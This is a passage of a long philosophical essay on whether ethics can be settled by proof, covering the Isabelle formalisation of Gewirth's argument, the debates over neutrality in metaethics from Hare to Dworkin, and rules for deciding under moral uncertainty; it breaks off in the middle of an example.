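- A is impossible in the circumstances exactly when somebody is interfering with it.

The proof defines a right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with one's having it. It first shows that my freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me. I therefore ought to have them, so it ought to be possible for me to have them. By the last premise, this means that nobody ought to interfere with my having them, so I have a right to them. The proof assumes nothing special about me, so the conclusion holds for everyone.

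In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) at first proved only that each agent must claim the right for itself. In April 2019 they added the stronger result that each agent must also accept the right of every other agent. The proof assistant Isabelle can verify the whole proof on an ordinary laptop in under a second. Another program, Nitpick, confirmed that the premises are consistent by finding a tiny imaginary case, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which they are all true.

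*Reason and Morality* (1980), a critical dissertation with the same title as Gewirth's book, concludes that Gewirth's attempt fails. It pays particular attention to universalizability, the principle that what is right for one person is right for anyone in a relevantly similar position. The check in Isabelle showed that, given the other premises, moving from "I" to "everyone" needs no extra moral principle, so a critic who still rejects the conclusion has to find something wrong earlier in the argument.

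### What the check leaves open

Most sceptics would object to step 5, where something good for me becomes something other people ought to respect. In the formal version, this step depends on the premise that what is necessarily good for an agent ought to be the case. The commented proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, explains that Gewirth did not state this premise. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the weakest premise they could find that made the proof work. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which presents the wider method, describes the problems they found and fixed in Gewirth's argument as minor. That seems to understate the problem, because the missing premise takes the argument from what someone values to what ought to happen.

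A poker player who is bluffing needs everyone else to fold, but nobody thinks the other players ought to. Gewirth could reply that a person can give up poker but can't give up having purposes altogether. This makes freedom far more important to me than winning a hand, but it doesn't obviously explain why my need should bind you, particularly if interfering with me would help you achieve your own purposes. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the obligation in their premise "instrumental", meaning that it serves the agent's own ends. But their symbol for "ought" doesn't specify whose ends the obligation serves, so the argument can turn advice to me into a demand on everyone.

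The premise about interference is also odd. It implies that if an earthquake makes it impossible for someone to be free and well, some individual is interfering. More generally, it implies that somebody is preventing every impossible thing, including square circles.

The added premise about goodness has an even stranger consequence, which is that everything possible is good for everyone. In this logic, A can be obligatory given B only if A and B are both true in at least one possible world. In the added premise, B is the claim that A is necessarily good for the agent, and the definitions make this claim true in all worlds or in none. So whenever the obligation holds, A is necessarily good for the agent, and the premise asserts the obligation for everything that is possible.

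This includes lacking freedom and well-being, which is possible under another premise. The steps that prove I ought to have them also prove that I ought to lack them, and that nobody ought to interfere with my lacking them. Nitpick still finds the premises consistent, because the logic allows conflicting obligations. The proof doesn't use the fact that I act for a purpose, which was supposed to be the basis of Gewirth's argument, so it would give the same right to an individual that never did anything.

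The fault is in the formalisation, not in Gewirth's argument. It is probably easy to repair by applying the premise only to things that are in fact necessarily good for the agent. The proof would then have to use the fact that I act. But Isabelle accepted the original version because every step follows from the premises. To notice the fault, a person has to draw out further consequences and find them absurd. Finding it absurd that people ought to lack freedom is an object-level judgement.

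Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention András Kornai's 2014 proposal to use Gewirth's principle as a safety mechanism for artificial general intelligence. A machine that recognised itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. This would work only if the machine also accepted the disputed premises, and someone would still have to tell it what counts as an agent. The same question comes up at dinner, where the vegetarian may think that a hen scratching for worms is acting on a purpose, while her friend says that the hen does not freely choose its purposes in Gewirth's sense. This is an example of relocated difficulty, because the disagreement about eating hens has become a disagreement about the definition of "agent".

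### Arguments that run both ways

Dai's *Morality Isn't Logical* gives a more general reason to doubt that ethics has proofs. Someone who has verified a proof in a consistent system doesn't have to worry that another proof will establish the opposite. Moral arguments give no such assurance, because people constantly make further arguments that reverse them or call them into question. Dai thought a person might reach entirely different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order or while in a different mood. For all anyone knows, someone thinking about fairness is moving from one conclusion to another at random.

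Suppose a vegetarian argues that eating dogs is wrong, and that if eating dogs is wrong, so is eating pigs. She concludes that eating pigs is wrong. Her friend accepts the second premise but is sure that eating pigs is fine, so he concludes that eating dogs is fine too. Both arguments are valid, and the proof assistant Isabelle would accept either. Given the premise they share, her view of dogs is inconsistent with his view of pigs, but logic doesn't determine which view to give up.

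Dai was responding to Yudkowsky, who had said that morality is logic. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't claim to derive his own moral arguments from axioms. He mostly appealed to reasons that he hoped other people shared, though he thought an exact description of those reasons must exist. Another participant compared moral philosophers to the Pythagoreans, who quarrelled over irrational numbers without clear definitions of number or proof. The participant argued that it was still possible to reason carefully about numbers despite this confusion, and that someone might yet do for ethics what Euclid did for mathematics.

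This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks careful moral reasoning is impossible, but Dai had claimed only that nobody knows how to do it yet and that it might be impossible. He admitted that decision theory, the study of rational choice, also lacks an agreed definition of correctness, but researchers there can reasonably expect the right answer to be simple, which helps them search for it. Ethics doesn't have that advantage if what people value is complicated. Asked for another subject that may be impossible to reason about carefully, Dai suggested the question of which sets really exist. That is an awkward example for his original contrast because it comes from the foundations of mathematics.

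### How secure the axioms of mathematics are

In *Moral Epistemology*, Clarke-Doane (2014) argues that the contrast overstates the advantage of mathematics. Since a proof shows only what follows from the axioms, anyone can prove moral claims too, by choosing moral axioms and deriving consequences from them. So mathematics has an advantage only if its axioms are more certain than moral ones, and he doubts that they are.

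One of Clarke-Doane's examples is the axiom of replacement in set theory. Roughly, if a definable rule assigns something to each member of a set, the things assigned also form a set. The axiom implies that there are extremely large infinite numbers, and few people would call it self-evident. Mathematicians accept it largely because they can use it to prove more modest claims that they already find plausible. Clarke-Doane compares this to reflective equilibrium in ethics.

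Competent people have also doubted or rejected much more basic axioms. George Boolos doubted that every set has a set of all its subsets. Weyl rejected the least upper bound principle, which is fundamental to calculus, and Edward Nelson rejected the principle that every whole number has a successor. Harvey Friedman reported seeing people question whether the number 2¹⁰⁰ exists.

One objection is that only a tiny minority dispute the axioms. Clarke-Doane answers that most mathematicians have no serious view about which axioms are true, because they work on what follows from them. He thinks we should count only those who do have a view, and disagreement among them is notorious. Both mathematics and ethics also include claims that hardly anyone denies, such as that 1 + 1 = 2 and that burning babies for fun is wrong. Religion and self-interest may explain some moral disagreement, but it is hard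 to explain disagreements about sets that way.

He seems to be right that proof doesn't make mathematics completely certain. But disagreement about axioms does much less harm in mathematics than in ethics. Engineers can build bridges without settling whether the axiom of replacement is true. A mathematician is often satisfied to learn that a theorem follows from certain axioms, and can study different axioms later. The two friends learn very little from being told that eating the hen is wrong if hens have rights, because they still have to decide whether to eat her.

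Science may provide some further support for mathematics. Gilbert Harman argued that physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe but never seem to need moral principles. Clarke-Doane replies that this supports at most the mathematics that science can't do without, which probably excludes the axiom of replacement. This leaves mathematics with a well-supported core and a disputed edge, whereas ethical disputes extend to everyday questions such as what to eat.

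Pigliucci (2014) argued in *The “meta” itch* that people can discuss moral questions without first settling what grounds morality, just as mathematicians kept working after Gödel's theorems ended the search for complete logical foundations. One of his readers objected that different ethical foundations sometimes lead to different answers, so people who disagree about whether an embryo has the same standing as a pregnant woman need to find out which assumptions they share. That seems right for some disputes, though finding shared assumptions is a smaller task than proving them.

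### Rawls on what should come first

John Rawls also appealed to logic and mathematics, but to support the opposite order of work from the one Muehlhauser recommended. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he compares moral philosophy to the study of grammar. A linguist looks for principles that classify sentences as a native speaker would. A moral philosopher can start by looking for principles that yield the judgements people make about justice when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain. People may then revise some of those judgements in light of the principles.

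Rawls thought that once philosophers had an accurate account of people's moral conceptions, questions of meaning and justification "may prove much easier to answer", and some might no longer be real questions. He cited as a precedent the progress of logic since Frege and Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory. Knowledge of the structure of logic and set theory had transformed the philosophy of mathematics "in a way that conceptual analysis and linguistic investigations never could".

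His main example is the discovery that some theories are complete and decidable while others are not. This helps his case less than it seems to, because the discovery belongs to metamathematics, the subject that supporters of the meta level cite. Still, logicians needed exactly stated theories of arithmetic and geometry before they could prove anything about them. Moral philosophers have very few such theories, and the formal version of Gewirth's shows how hard it is to write one down that doesn't imply something absurd.

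Rawls did not claim to have a method that would satisfy Dai. He allowed that a person's starting judgements, or the course of their reflection, might affect the conclusions they reach. He left open whether there is a single equilibrium, or any at all, and thought it useless to speculate about this in the book. He wrote that only the views of the author and the reader counted for the book's purposes.

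He was much more confident that logic and definitions alone could never yield a substantive theory of justice. If he was right, the premises that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call "meaning postulates" must do more than explain what words mean. The postulate that derives what ought to be the case from what is good for an agent plainly does. But R. M. Hare thought the logic of moral words could provide much of a method for answering moral questions.

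## Metaethics as a neutral study of moral language

Hare came near the end of a line of English-speaking philosophers who studied moral words, most of whom hoped to avoid taking sides on moral questions. G. E. Moore started it, more or less by accident, with *Principia Ethica* in 1903. He argued that nobody can define "good". If someone proposes "pleasant", people can still sensibly ask whether pleasant things are good, and the same is true of any other definition. Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property which people recognise directly. In 1936 A. J. Ayer agreed that the definitions fail but saw no need for the property. He thought that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing and states nothing true or false. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson added that people say such things to change each other's attitudes. Hare thought moral judgements were closer to commands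 that apply to everybody in the same position.

Moore did not try to be neutral. He thought the most valuable things in the world were the enjoyment of beautiful objects and of other people's company. Stevenson wanted to stay neutral, because an analyst who tried to answer questions about what is good or right might end up pleading for a particular moral code. On the first page of *Ethics and Language* (1944), he called those questions by far the most important in ethics but left them unanswered. He described his own job as "sharpening the tools which others employ". Mary Midgley quotes that page in a 1974 essay, reprinted in the Aristotelian Society's *Methods in Ethics* (2015). She also quotes a stricter statement from Hare's *Freedom and Reason*, that the results of studying the logic of moral words are not moral judgements and do not entail any, even in combination with facts.

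This kind of study seems easier than arguing about right and wrong because anyone who analyses the word "right" can check the result against what competent speakers say. In a reply to Midgley, Roger Crisp imagines a staunch utilitarian who defines "right" as "utility-maximising", as Crisp says Jeremy Bentham and Moore both did. If that were what the word meant, a vegetarian who thinks it isn't right to kill a hen even when doing so maximises utility would be contradicting herself, like someone who talks about a married bachelor. She obviously isn't, even if she is wrong about the hen. Her meat-eating friend can see this too, so they can both reject the definition without first agreeing on whether it is right to kill the hen.

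### The price of neutrality

Bloomfield's *Archimedeanism and Why Metaethics Matters* gives an exact test for neutrality. A metaethical claim is neutral about a moral claim if a person could consistently accept both, reject both, or accept either without the other. For example, all four combinations seem consistent for the metaethical claim that no moral properties exist independently of people's minds and the moral claim that abortion is immoral.

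A claim that passes the test can't decide the moral question by itself, but it might help to decide it when combined with other claims. Suppose "wrong" means "what well-informed people would disapprove of", which is roughly what ideal-observer theories hold. Vegetarians and meat-eaters could both accept this definition, so it passes. But if psychologists then found that well-informed people would disapprove of roasting hens, the definition and the finding together would imply that roasting hens is wrong. The definition is therefore neutral by Bloomfield's test but not by Hare's, which also rules out claims that yield moral conclusions only when combined with facts.

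Definitions like this one are useful, but people can object to them on moral grounds. If well-informed people turned out to be callous about hens, the vegetarian would probably conclude that those people were wrong, and reject the definition because of what she already believes about hens. So a metaethicist must choose between a theory that does not help settle the friends' dispute and one that the losing side has a moral reason to reject.

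### Hare's route from "ought" to utilitarianism

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to escape this choice. He still regarded the logic of moral words as neutral, but he argued that anyone who uses "ought" in the ordinary way, thinks consistently and knows the facts will come to accept a form of utilitarianism. On this view, people ought to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, with stronger preferences counting for more.

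Suppose Ruth wants to play the drums at midnight and her neighbour Sam wants to sleep. Hare's argument applies to them roughly as follows.

1. If Ruth says that she ought to play, she is not just describing something. She is prescribing it, and if she is sincere she will act on it.
2. "Ought" applies to everyone in the same position. So Ruth must prescribe the same thing for every situation exactly like this one, including an imaginary one in which she has Sam's place, his tiredness and his wishes.
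3. To decide whether she can accept that, she has to know what it is like to be Sam, including how much he wants to sleep.
4. She does not fully know this until she herself wants, as strongly as Sam does, to have quiet if she were in his place.
5. Ruth now has both preferences, so she can settle the conflict as she would settle one between any two of her own wishes, by letting the stronger win.
6. The same reasoning works for any number of people. The only prescription Ruth can accept for all of them is the one that best satisfies their preferences overall.

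If we could measure the strength of these wishes, Ruth's might be 3 and Sam's 8, so she ought not to play. Three neighbours who each wanted quiet with a strength of 2 would also outweigh her, by 6 to 3. Nobody has told Ruth that other people's wishes matter as much as her own. The argument is so impressive because it seems to derive this from the word "ought" and some facts about the neighbours.

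Critics suspect that a moral premise enters at step 4. Before a party, a woman might give her car keys to a friend and tell him not to return them if she is drunk, however much she begs. She may know from experience exactly how badly she will want them, and still not want her drunken self to get them. So someone can know all about a preference, and even expect to have it, without wanting anyone to satisfy it. Hare set aside wishes like hers, which people have now about what they will want later, and counted only what people want at a given time for that same time. This may be a sensible policy, but it is hard to see how it follows from the meaning of "ought".

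Hare also argued for step 4 by claiming that thinking of an imagined person as "I" already involves caring whether that person gets what they want. If so, Ruth can't really imagine being Sam without taking on his wish for sleep. But the woman at the party seems to be a counterexample, since she has no doubt that the drunk person will be her. Hare's claim builds a good deal of sympathy into the meaning of "I", and a critic can fairly ask what justifies that.

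Step 5 is just as open to objection, because it weighs each preference by its strength, whatever the preference is for. If another neighbour simply enjoys seeing Ruth frustrated, his spite counts towards the total. The vegetarian's conviction that killing hens for pleasure is wrong also counts as just one more preference, which can be outweighed if enough people like chicken. Hare thought that in everyday life people should mostly follow simple moral rules and save this kind of weighing for choosing the rules, which makes the results less strange in practice. But utilitarians and their opponents disagree precisely about whether rights and convictions are just preferences.

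The test that ruled out Bentham's definition is also a problem for Hare. A person who says "Ruth ought to be free to play, however much her spiteful neighbour minds" may be mistaken, but she hasn't misused the word "ought". If the logic of the word led to utilitarianism, Kant would have misunderstood the German word for "ought". Hare allowed that people can avoid his conclusion by making no moral judgements at all, but that is little help to those who want to make them without being utilitarians.

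Midgley had already objected to step 2 as it appeared in Hare's earlier books. In the Bible, King David takes another man's wife, and the prophet Nathan tells him about a rich man who stole a poor man's lamb. David is meant to see that the cases are alike. Midgley wrote that, on Hare's view, David could have replied that he had never stolen any sheep. Ruth or David would need a concept such as fairness or consideration to recognise which cases are similar before applying a judgement to all of them. The 1981 argument mostly avoids this problem by using imaginary cases that are exactly alike except for who is who. But it then has no concept to pick out what matters in a case and must rely entirely on preferences, so it becomes even more important whether preferences are all that counts.

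### Choosing which words to study

Midgley's main complaint was that Stevenson and Hare wrote about a handful of very general words, above all "good", "right" and "ought", and treated the rest of moral language as content to be filled in later. She thought this choice was itself a moral one. Stevenson analysed "this is wrong" as "I disapprove; do so as well", which doesn't help someone who wants to say what is wrong with subliminal advertising. They need to distinguish persuading people from manipulating them, or treating them as people from treating them as things. Midgley proposed that philosophers study words like "need", "exploitation", "maturity" and "despair". Instead of neutrality, she recommended impartiality, which means having a view of one's own but stating and examining the alternatives fairly.

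Midgley also thought the demand for neutrality undermined itself, since the demand is not neutral. Crisp answers that Stevenson was giving advice about how to find things out, and such advice need not be moral. He also thinks impartiality is a poor substitute for neutrality, and asks how Joe Frazier would have felt in 1971 if Muhammad Ali's trainer had turned up to referee their fight, promising to be impartial.

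Crisp accepts, though, that the choice of which questions and concepts to begin with may be partly moral, and that philosophers have rarely defended their choice. He recommends choosing a few concepts carefully and being as neutral as possible after that. Even Henry Sidgwick, whom he admires for working this way, quite often interrupted a supposedly even-handed survey of common-sense morality with utilitarian objections. Crisp seems right about neutrality as a working habit. An analyst can try, well or badly, not to favour either side when defining "right". But this doesn't make the starting point neutral, so some of the moral disagreement has moved into the choice of what to analyse.

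### Dworkin's argument that there is no outside

Hare's critics thought his theory had a hidden moral premise, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought the same of nearly all metaethics. Tiefensee (2014), in *Expressivism, Anti-Archimedeanism and Supervenience*, describes the orthodox view that Dworkin was attacking, on which metaethics is a non-moral subject that examines moral judgements from a standpoint outside ethics. Dworkin called such standpoints "archimedean", after Archimedes, who said he could move the earth if he had a firm place to stand.

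In *Objectivity and Truth*, Dworkin (1996) imagines a speech in which he says that abortion is wrong. He then adds that he isn't just venting his feelings, that abortion is objectively, universally and absolutely wrong, and that its wrongness is part of the fabric of the universe. Metaethicists would count the first statement as a moral judgement and the rest as philosophy. Sceptics among them say they can reject the philosophy without affecting the moral judgement.

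Dworkin replies that the additions are moral judgements too. Someone who calls abortion "objectively" wrong means that this isn't just a matter of taste, as his dislike of football may be, and that abortion would be wrong even if nobody minded it. "Universally" means that it is wrong in every culture. "Absolutely" means that nothing ever outweighs its wrongness, not even saving the mother's life. People argue about all of these claims on moral grounds. Anyone who denies that abortion is objectively wrong in this sense is expressing the moral opinion that there is nothing wrong with it in a society that approves of it.

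A metaethicist could answer that the additions also have a purely philosophical meaning. Dworkin considers each candidate for that meaning and rejects it.

One theory holds that moral properties are like the disgustingness of rotten eggs, which consists in the fact that rotten eggs disgust people. On this view, the wickedness of genocide consists in people's horrified reaction to it. Although this sounds like a claim about what kind of property wickedness is, it implies that genocide would stop being wicked if people stopped being horrified, and most people would object to that on moral grounds. A defender of the theory can avoid this implication by specifying the reactions of people as they are now. But the theory then implies that genocide would not have been wicked if humans had evolved to feel differently about it, which is nearly as objectionable.

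Someone who calls wrongness a real fact might instead mean that it causes people's moral beliefs, as light from a tree causes people to see the tree. Dworkin parodies this idea by imagining moral particles, called "morons", that act on the nervous system. He says that nobody believes in such particles or defends a view about abortion by mentioning them.

Dworkin also considers Simon Blackburn, who holds that moral judgements express attitudes but agrees that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone felt about it. Blackburn treats this second claim as a moral judgement too, so it also expresses an attitude. Dworkin asks what that leaves Blackburn to deny. If Blackburn accepts "the wrongness of cruelty doesn't depend on our attitudes" as a moral judgement, it is hard to see how "cruelty is wrong as a matter of fact" could be a philosophical mistake.

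If Dworkin is right, sceptics are not neutral in moral arguments. In a dispute about aborting a badly damaged foetus, one person may think abortion is forbidden, another that it is required and a third that it is permitted. A fourth says they are all mistaken because no moral judgement is true. Dworkin points out that the fourth person thinks it a mistake to demand or oppose the abortion on moral grounds, and so gives the same practical advice as the third.

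### How well the argument survives its critics

Russ Shafer-Landau, Michael Smith and Daniel Star all objected to this treatment of the sceptic. Someone who thinks there are no moral properties doesn't think abortion is either wrong or permitted, since being wrong and being permitted are both moral properties. Lang (2010), in *How Far Can You Go with Quietism?*, regards this as a minor objection that Dworkin's position can survive.

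Zangwill (1996) raises a more serious objection to Dworkin. Dworkin shows that people can understand claims about objectivity as moral claims, but not that they have to, and he puts the burden of proof on his opponents without much argument. Zangwill thinks there is an obvious question to ask from outside morality about what explains people's moral judgements and whether moral facts play any part in the explanation. It doesn't matter that nobody mentions moral particles when arguing about abortion, because people can make moral judgements without knowing what explains them, just as the ancient Greeks could see perfectly well although some of them had quite false theories of vision.

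Bloomfield examines the sentence "There is no right answer to the question whether slavery is wicked." Dworkin thinks that anyone who says this is committed to condoning slavery. As Bloomfield reconstructs the reasoning, if there is no right answer, then it is false that slavery is wicked, and so slavery is not wicked. But by the same reasoning, it is also false that slavery is *not* wicked, and so slavery is wicked. The sentence would imply both conclusions, which suggests that something is wrong with the reasoning. Bloomfield thinks the sentence means different things in different conversations. A bigot who says it may mean that the considerations for and against slavery are evenly balanced, which is a disgraceful moral opinion. A cultural relativist who says it to a moral realist may just be denying that moral questions have answers that hold for everyone.

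Bloomfield also objects that Dworkin's claim "There is no standpoint outside morality" doesn't look like a moral judgement, since nobody could work out from it how to treat anyone. If it is a claim from outside morality, it refutes itself. Bloomfield notes that Kenneth Ehrenberg made a similar point in 2008. The objection succeeds, but it may not matter much. Lang thinks Dworkin could simply admit that he is doing metaethics. Dworkin's important claim is that metaethics can't supply a foundation for moral judgements, and he can keep it without contradicting himself.

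Bloomfield doesn't think neutrality has to be all or nothing. The theory that wickedness consists in people's reactions fails his test for claims about what would be wrong if people felt differently, so Dworkin is right about at least the simple version of that theory, though Bloomfield credits James Dreier with constructing a neutral version. The claim that no moral properties exist independently of minds seems to pass when the question is abortion.

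Some disputes that look neutral are not. Tristram McPherson imagined two religious utilitarians who agree that an act is right exactly when it maximises happiness, and also exactly when God approves of it. They disagree only about whether God's approval is what *makes* it right. McPherson meant them to share all their moral views and differ in metaethics. Orsi replies that they disagree about what makes acts right, which is clearly a moral question. He tentatively adds that the answer would affect what kind of respect people owe to God.

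Orsi still thinks metaethics survives, for a reason he finds in Dworkin's own article. Dworkin says that anyone who thought wickedness consisted in the moral particles would be making a preposterous moral claim. But he also objects that nobody thinks mentioning the particles would support a view about abortion, and Orsi takes this as a point about what it is appropriate to say in a moral argument. Dworkin similarly objects to the view that anyone who is wrong about morality must suffer from some ignorance or mental defect, because people have no business accusing their opponents of this without evidence. Orsi suggests that metaethical theories have consequences for how people should conduct moral arguments, even if they have none for what is right or wrong. The "should" might be moral, but it might also be about good evidence or useful conversation, much as Crisp said of Stevenson's advice.

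For example, Orsi discusses an argument by David Enoch against theories that treat moral disagreements as clashes of preference. If two friends want to see different films, they can reasonably toss a coin. If moral judgements just express preferences, it should be equally reasonable to toss a coin over whether to kill the hen. But the vegetarian would be appalled, and many people who disagree with her about hens would understand why.

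This is probably the best answer to Dworkin, but it leaves metaethics with a smaller role than its supporters once expected. Bloomfield compares metaethics to the dispute over whether science aims at true theories or only at theories that fit observations. A physicist who takes the second view can use contradictory theories if both fit the observations, while a physicist who wants the truth can't be content with that. The dispute may affect how physicists argue about quarks, but it won't establish how quarks behave. Similarly, Bloomfield expects metaethics to affect moral education and how people handle disagreement, but he accepts that it won't by itself settle whether abortion or capital punishment is wrong.

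### What agreement among philosophers is worth

If metaethics doesn't decide object-level questions, philosophers should be able to agree about those questions while disagreeing about metaethics, and they seem to do so. In Bourget and Chalmers' survey, far more philosophers thought first-trimester abortion permissible than favoured moral realism or any one normative theory. Unless very different people answered each question, a fair number of non-realists must agree with the realists about abortion. Those who think abortion permissible can't all have reached that view from the same normative theory either.

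Agreement among philosophers about abortion doesn't show that they are probably right, or that the question is easier than the one about realism. Dworkin points out that people don't normally treat the popularity of a moral opinion as evidence that it is true, and he asks why they should treat disagreement as evidence that it is false. Whether agreement or disagreement counts as evidence depends on what causes the opinions. Dworkin's example is unicorn sightings. If every witness described a completely different animal, nobody should believe any of them, however many there were, because real unicorns would have produced more similar reports. For the same reason, matching reports from people who had never met would be evidence of unicorns. But Dworkin doesn't think that moral facts cause moral beliefs in the way that animals cause sightings. He adds that philosophers disagree even more about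 philosophy than people do about morality, and that nobody infers from this that every philosophical theory is false.

Zangwill thinks this misses the point of J. L. Mackie's argument from disagreement. Mackie asked what best explains the variety of moral opinions, and didn't claim that the variety alone proved anything. The same question applies to agreement, because the percentage of philosophers who think abortion permissible doesn't show why they think so. If most of them examined the arguments separately and found the same ones convincing, their agreement is some evidence that abortion is permissible, but if they agree because they went to similar universities and have similar friends, a thousand of their opinions are little more evidence than one.

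Agreement is also a poor sign that a question was easy. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, but reaching that point took centuries of argument and, in the United States, a civil war.

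## Deciding under uncertainty about which moral theory is right

If a moral question can take centuries to settle, people need a way to decide what to do in the meantime. Someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true might be able to decide by dividing their confidence among several theories and following a rule for combining them. People who disagree about the theories might still agree on the rule.

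In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that we should be unsure about most contested moral questions, because ethics is hard, thoughtful people disagree and nearly everyone is overconfident. In experiments, people who claim to be 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can run that test on moral beliefs, but it would be surprising if people were much better at judging how certain to be about them.

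In one of their examples, also set at dinner, Jane can order foie gras or vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter morally, but it might. The risotto is better if animals matter and no worse if they don't, so it seems obvious that she should order it, and she doesn't need to know how likely each view is. Few choices are like this. The friend who wants roast chicken likes it more than risotto, so he has to ask how much moral risk the extra pleasure is worth.

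### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

A person's credence in a theory is how confident they are that it is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, expressed as a number where the theory allows it. When the numbers from different theories are comparable, MacAskill and colleagues recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

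EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory. One multiplies the two numbers for each theory and adds up the results.

They support the rule by comparing moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts. A doctor who doesn't know which of two diseases a patient has should prefer a drug that nearly cures either to one that cures the first but is fatal with the second. They then give the doctor, Susan, a moral version of the problem. She has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole dose would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, and splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

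| Option | Chimpanzees count for nothing | Chimpanzees count equally | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Under the rule, Susan should split the drug. On either view, another option is slightly better, so she can be certain that splitting is not the best thing to do. But each alternative has an even chance of being seriously wrong, so choosing one would be reckless. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that "ought" has a second sense, which depends on what a person thinks the moral possibilities are. They call an option that a person ought to choose in this sense "appropriate".

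### Comparing values between theories

Susan's problem is fairly easy because both views agree about how much Anne's welfare is worth, which gives them a common unit. Most moral theories don't share one. Suppose a donor can give £100 either to a charity that buys malaria nets (A) or to a campaign to get hens out of cages (B). She has a credence of 0.7 in a theory that favours the charity and 0.3 in one that favours the campaign.

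| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.7) | Theory 2 (credence 0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 6 |

So A wins by 7 to 6. If we double every number in theory 2, B gets 40 instead of 20 and wins by 12 to 7, even though theory 2 still ranks the options the same way and we have learned nothing new about hens or malaria. Even raising the 20 to 24 would have made B win.

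Within a single theory, the unit of choiceworthiness is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a theory implies that the gap between two options is three times the gap between two others, doubling all the numbers doesn't change that. Calculating expected choiceworthiness also requires a way to convert one theory's units into another's, which neither theory supplies. A utilitarian can compare two amounts of suffering and a Kantian can compare two broken promises, but it isn't clear what would make a broken promise on the Kantian's theory as bad as a certain amount of suffering on the utilitarian's.

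The exchange rate doesn't always matter much. Susan should still split the drug if we take the column where chimpanzees count equally and multiply its numbers by 24 or divide them by 47. The rule is much more reliable when some compromise is close to the best option according to every theory.

In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney favours treating all moral theories as claims about a single scale of choiceworthiness. The original and doubled versions of theory 2 are then different theories, and the donor should divide her credence between them. If she gives each 0.15, B wins by 9 to 7. The calculation now has a definite answer, but to reach it she has to judge how likely it is that hens matter this much rather than twice as much. This relocates the difficulty, since how much hens matter was a large part of what she didn't know.

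In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins proposes that the donor ask how much she wants each option, supposing a given theory is true. All the numbers then measure her own desires, so they are easier to compare. But her answer depends on how much she cares. Someone who would only mildly want to free the hens, even supposing that caging them is an atrocity, can count the atrocity as a minor matter, though a vegetarian would say that caring so little is a moral failing.

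Jennifer Carr claims that one can maximise expected value without comparing moral theories, which Aboodi singles out as the unique feature of her proposal. It is hard to see how this could work, because calculating an expected value requires putting all the numbers on one scale, and doing that seems to involve comparing the theories.

### Rules that avoid the comparison

The simplest alternative, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory one has most credence in. The donor then buys malaria nets, whatever units the theories use. But the rule also lets somebody who is 51% confident that hens don't matter treat them however he likes. What it recommends can also depend on how people count theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in Kantianism and 0.6 in utilitarianism, then realises that utilitarianism comes in two versions, which she finds equally plausible. Each version gets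 0.3, so Kantianism becomes her favourite theory, although her total credence in utilitarianism is still 0.6.

My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing whichever option is most likely to be right, avoids the counting problem. But it rules out splitting the drug in Susan's case, because splitting has no chance of being right.

Some theories only rank options and don't give them numbers. The Borda rule, which comes from the study of voting, gives an option one point for every option it beats according to a theory, and weights the points by credence in that theory. If the only options are the nets (A) and the hens (B), A wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If we add two more options, giving the hens £99 or £98 and throwing the rest away, the result changes. Waste is bad on both theories, so theory 1 ranks the four options A, B, £99, £98, while theory 2 ranks them B, £99, £98, A. A now scores 3 × 0.7 = 2.1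 and B scores 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.3, so adding two options that nobody would choose makes the hens win.

Variance normalisation is for theories that give options numerical scores but share no common unit. It rescales each theory's scores so that they have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Theory 1's scores for A and B become 1 and −1, and theory 2's become −1 and 1. A wins by 0.4 to −0.4, and doubling theory 2's original scores has no effect. But if we equalise the variance over only the options at hand, a theory on which the choice hardly matters has as much influence, for a given credence, as one on which it matters a great deal. We could equalise over everything a person might ever do instead, but then someone has to decide which actions to include.

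MacAskill and colleagues use all three methods, depending on what the theories provide. They use expected choiceworthiness for theories that share a unit, variance normalisation for theories that assign numerical values to options but share no unit, and the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. This is sensible, but it requires knowing which theories share a unit, and philosophers disagree about that.

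Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates can trade votes, so theory 1's delegates might concede on dinner in return for support on keeping promises. Each delegate only has to know how much an issue matters on their own theory. But if the majority always wins, the 70 delegates for theory 1 have no reason to bargain with the other 30, and the parliament does whatever theory 1 recommends. One remedy is to have the delegates bargain as if a lottery weighted by votes would decide. The deal they reach then depends on what would happen if they failed to agree, because delegates who expect to do well anyway can demand more. The same problem arises when combining the wishes of different people.

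In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson found a problem that most of these rules share. In some cases My Favourite Theory prescribes a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person has any credence in. He argues that the problem extends to My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and variance normalisation. The problem is easiest to see with My Favourite Option. Suppose someone has a credence of one third in each of three theories and receives three offers in a row. The numbers show how much better or worse accepting is than refusing.

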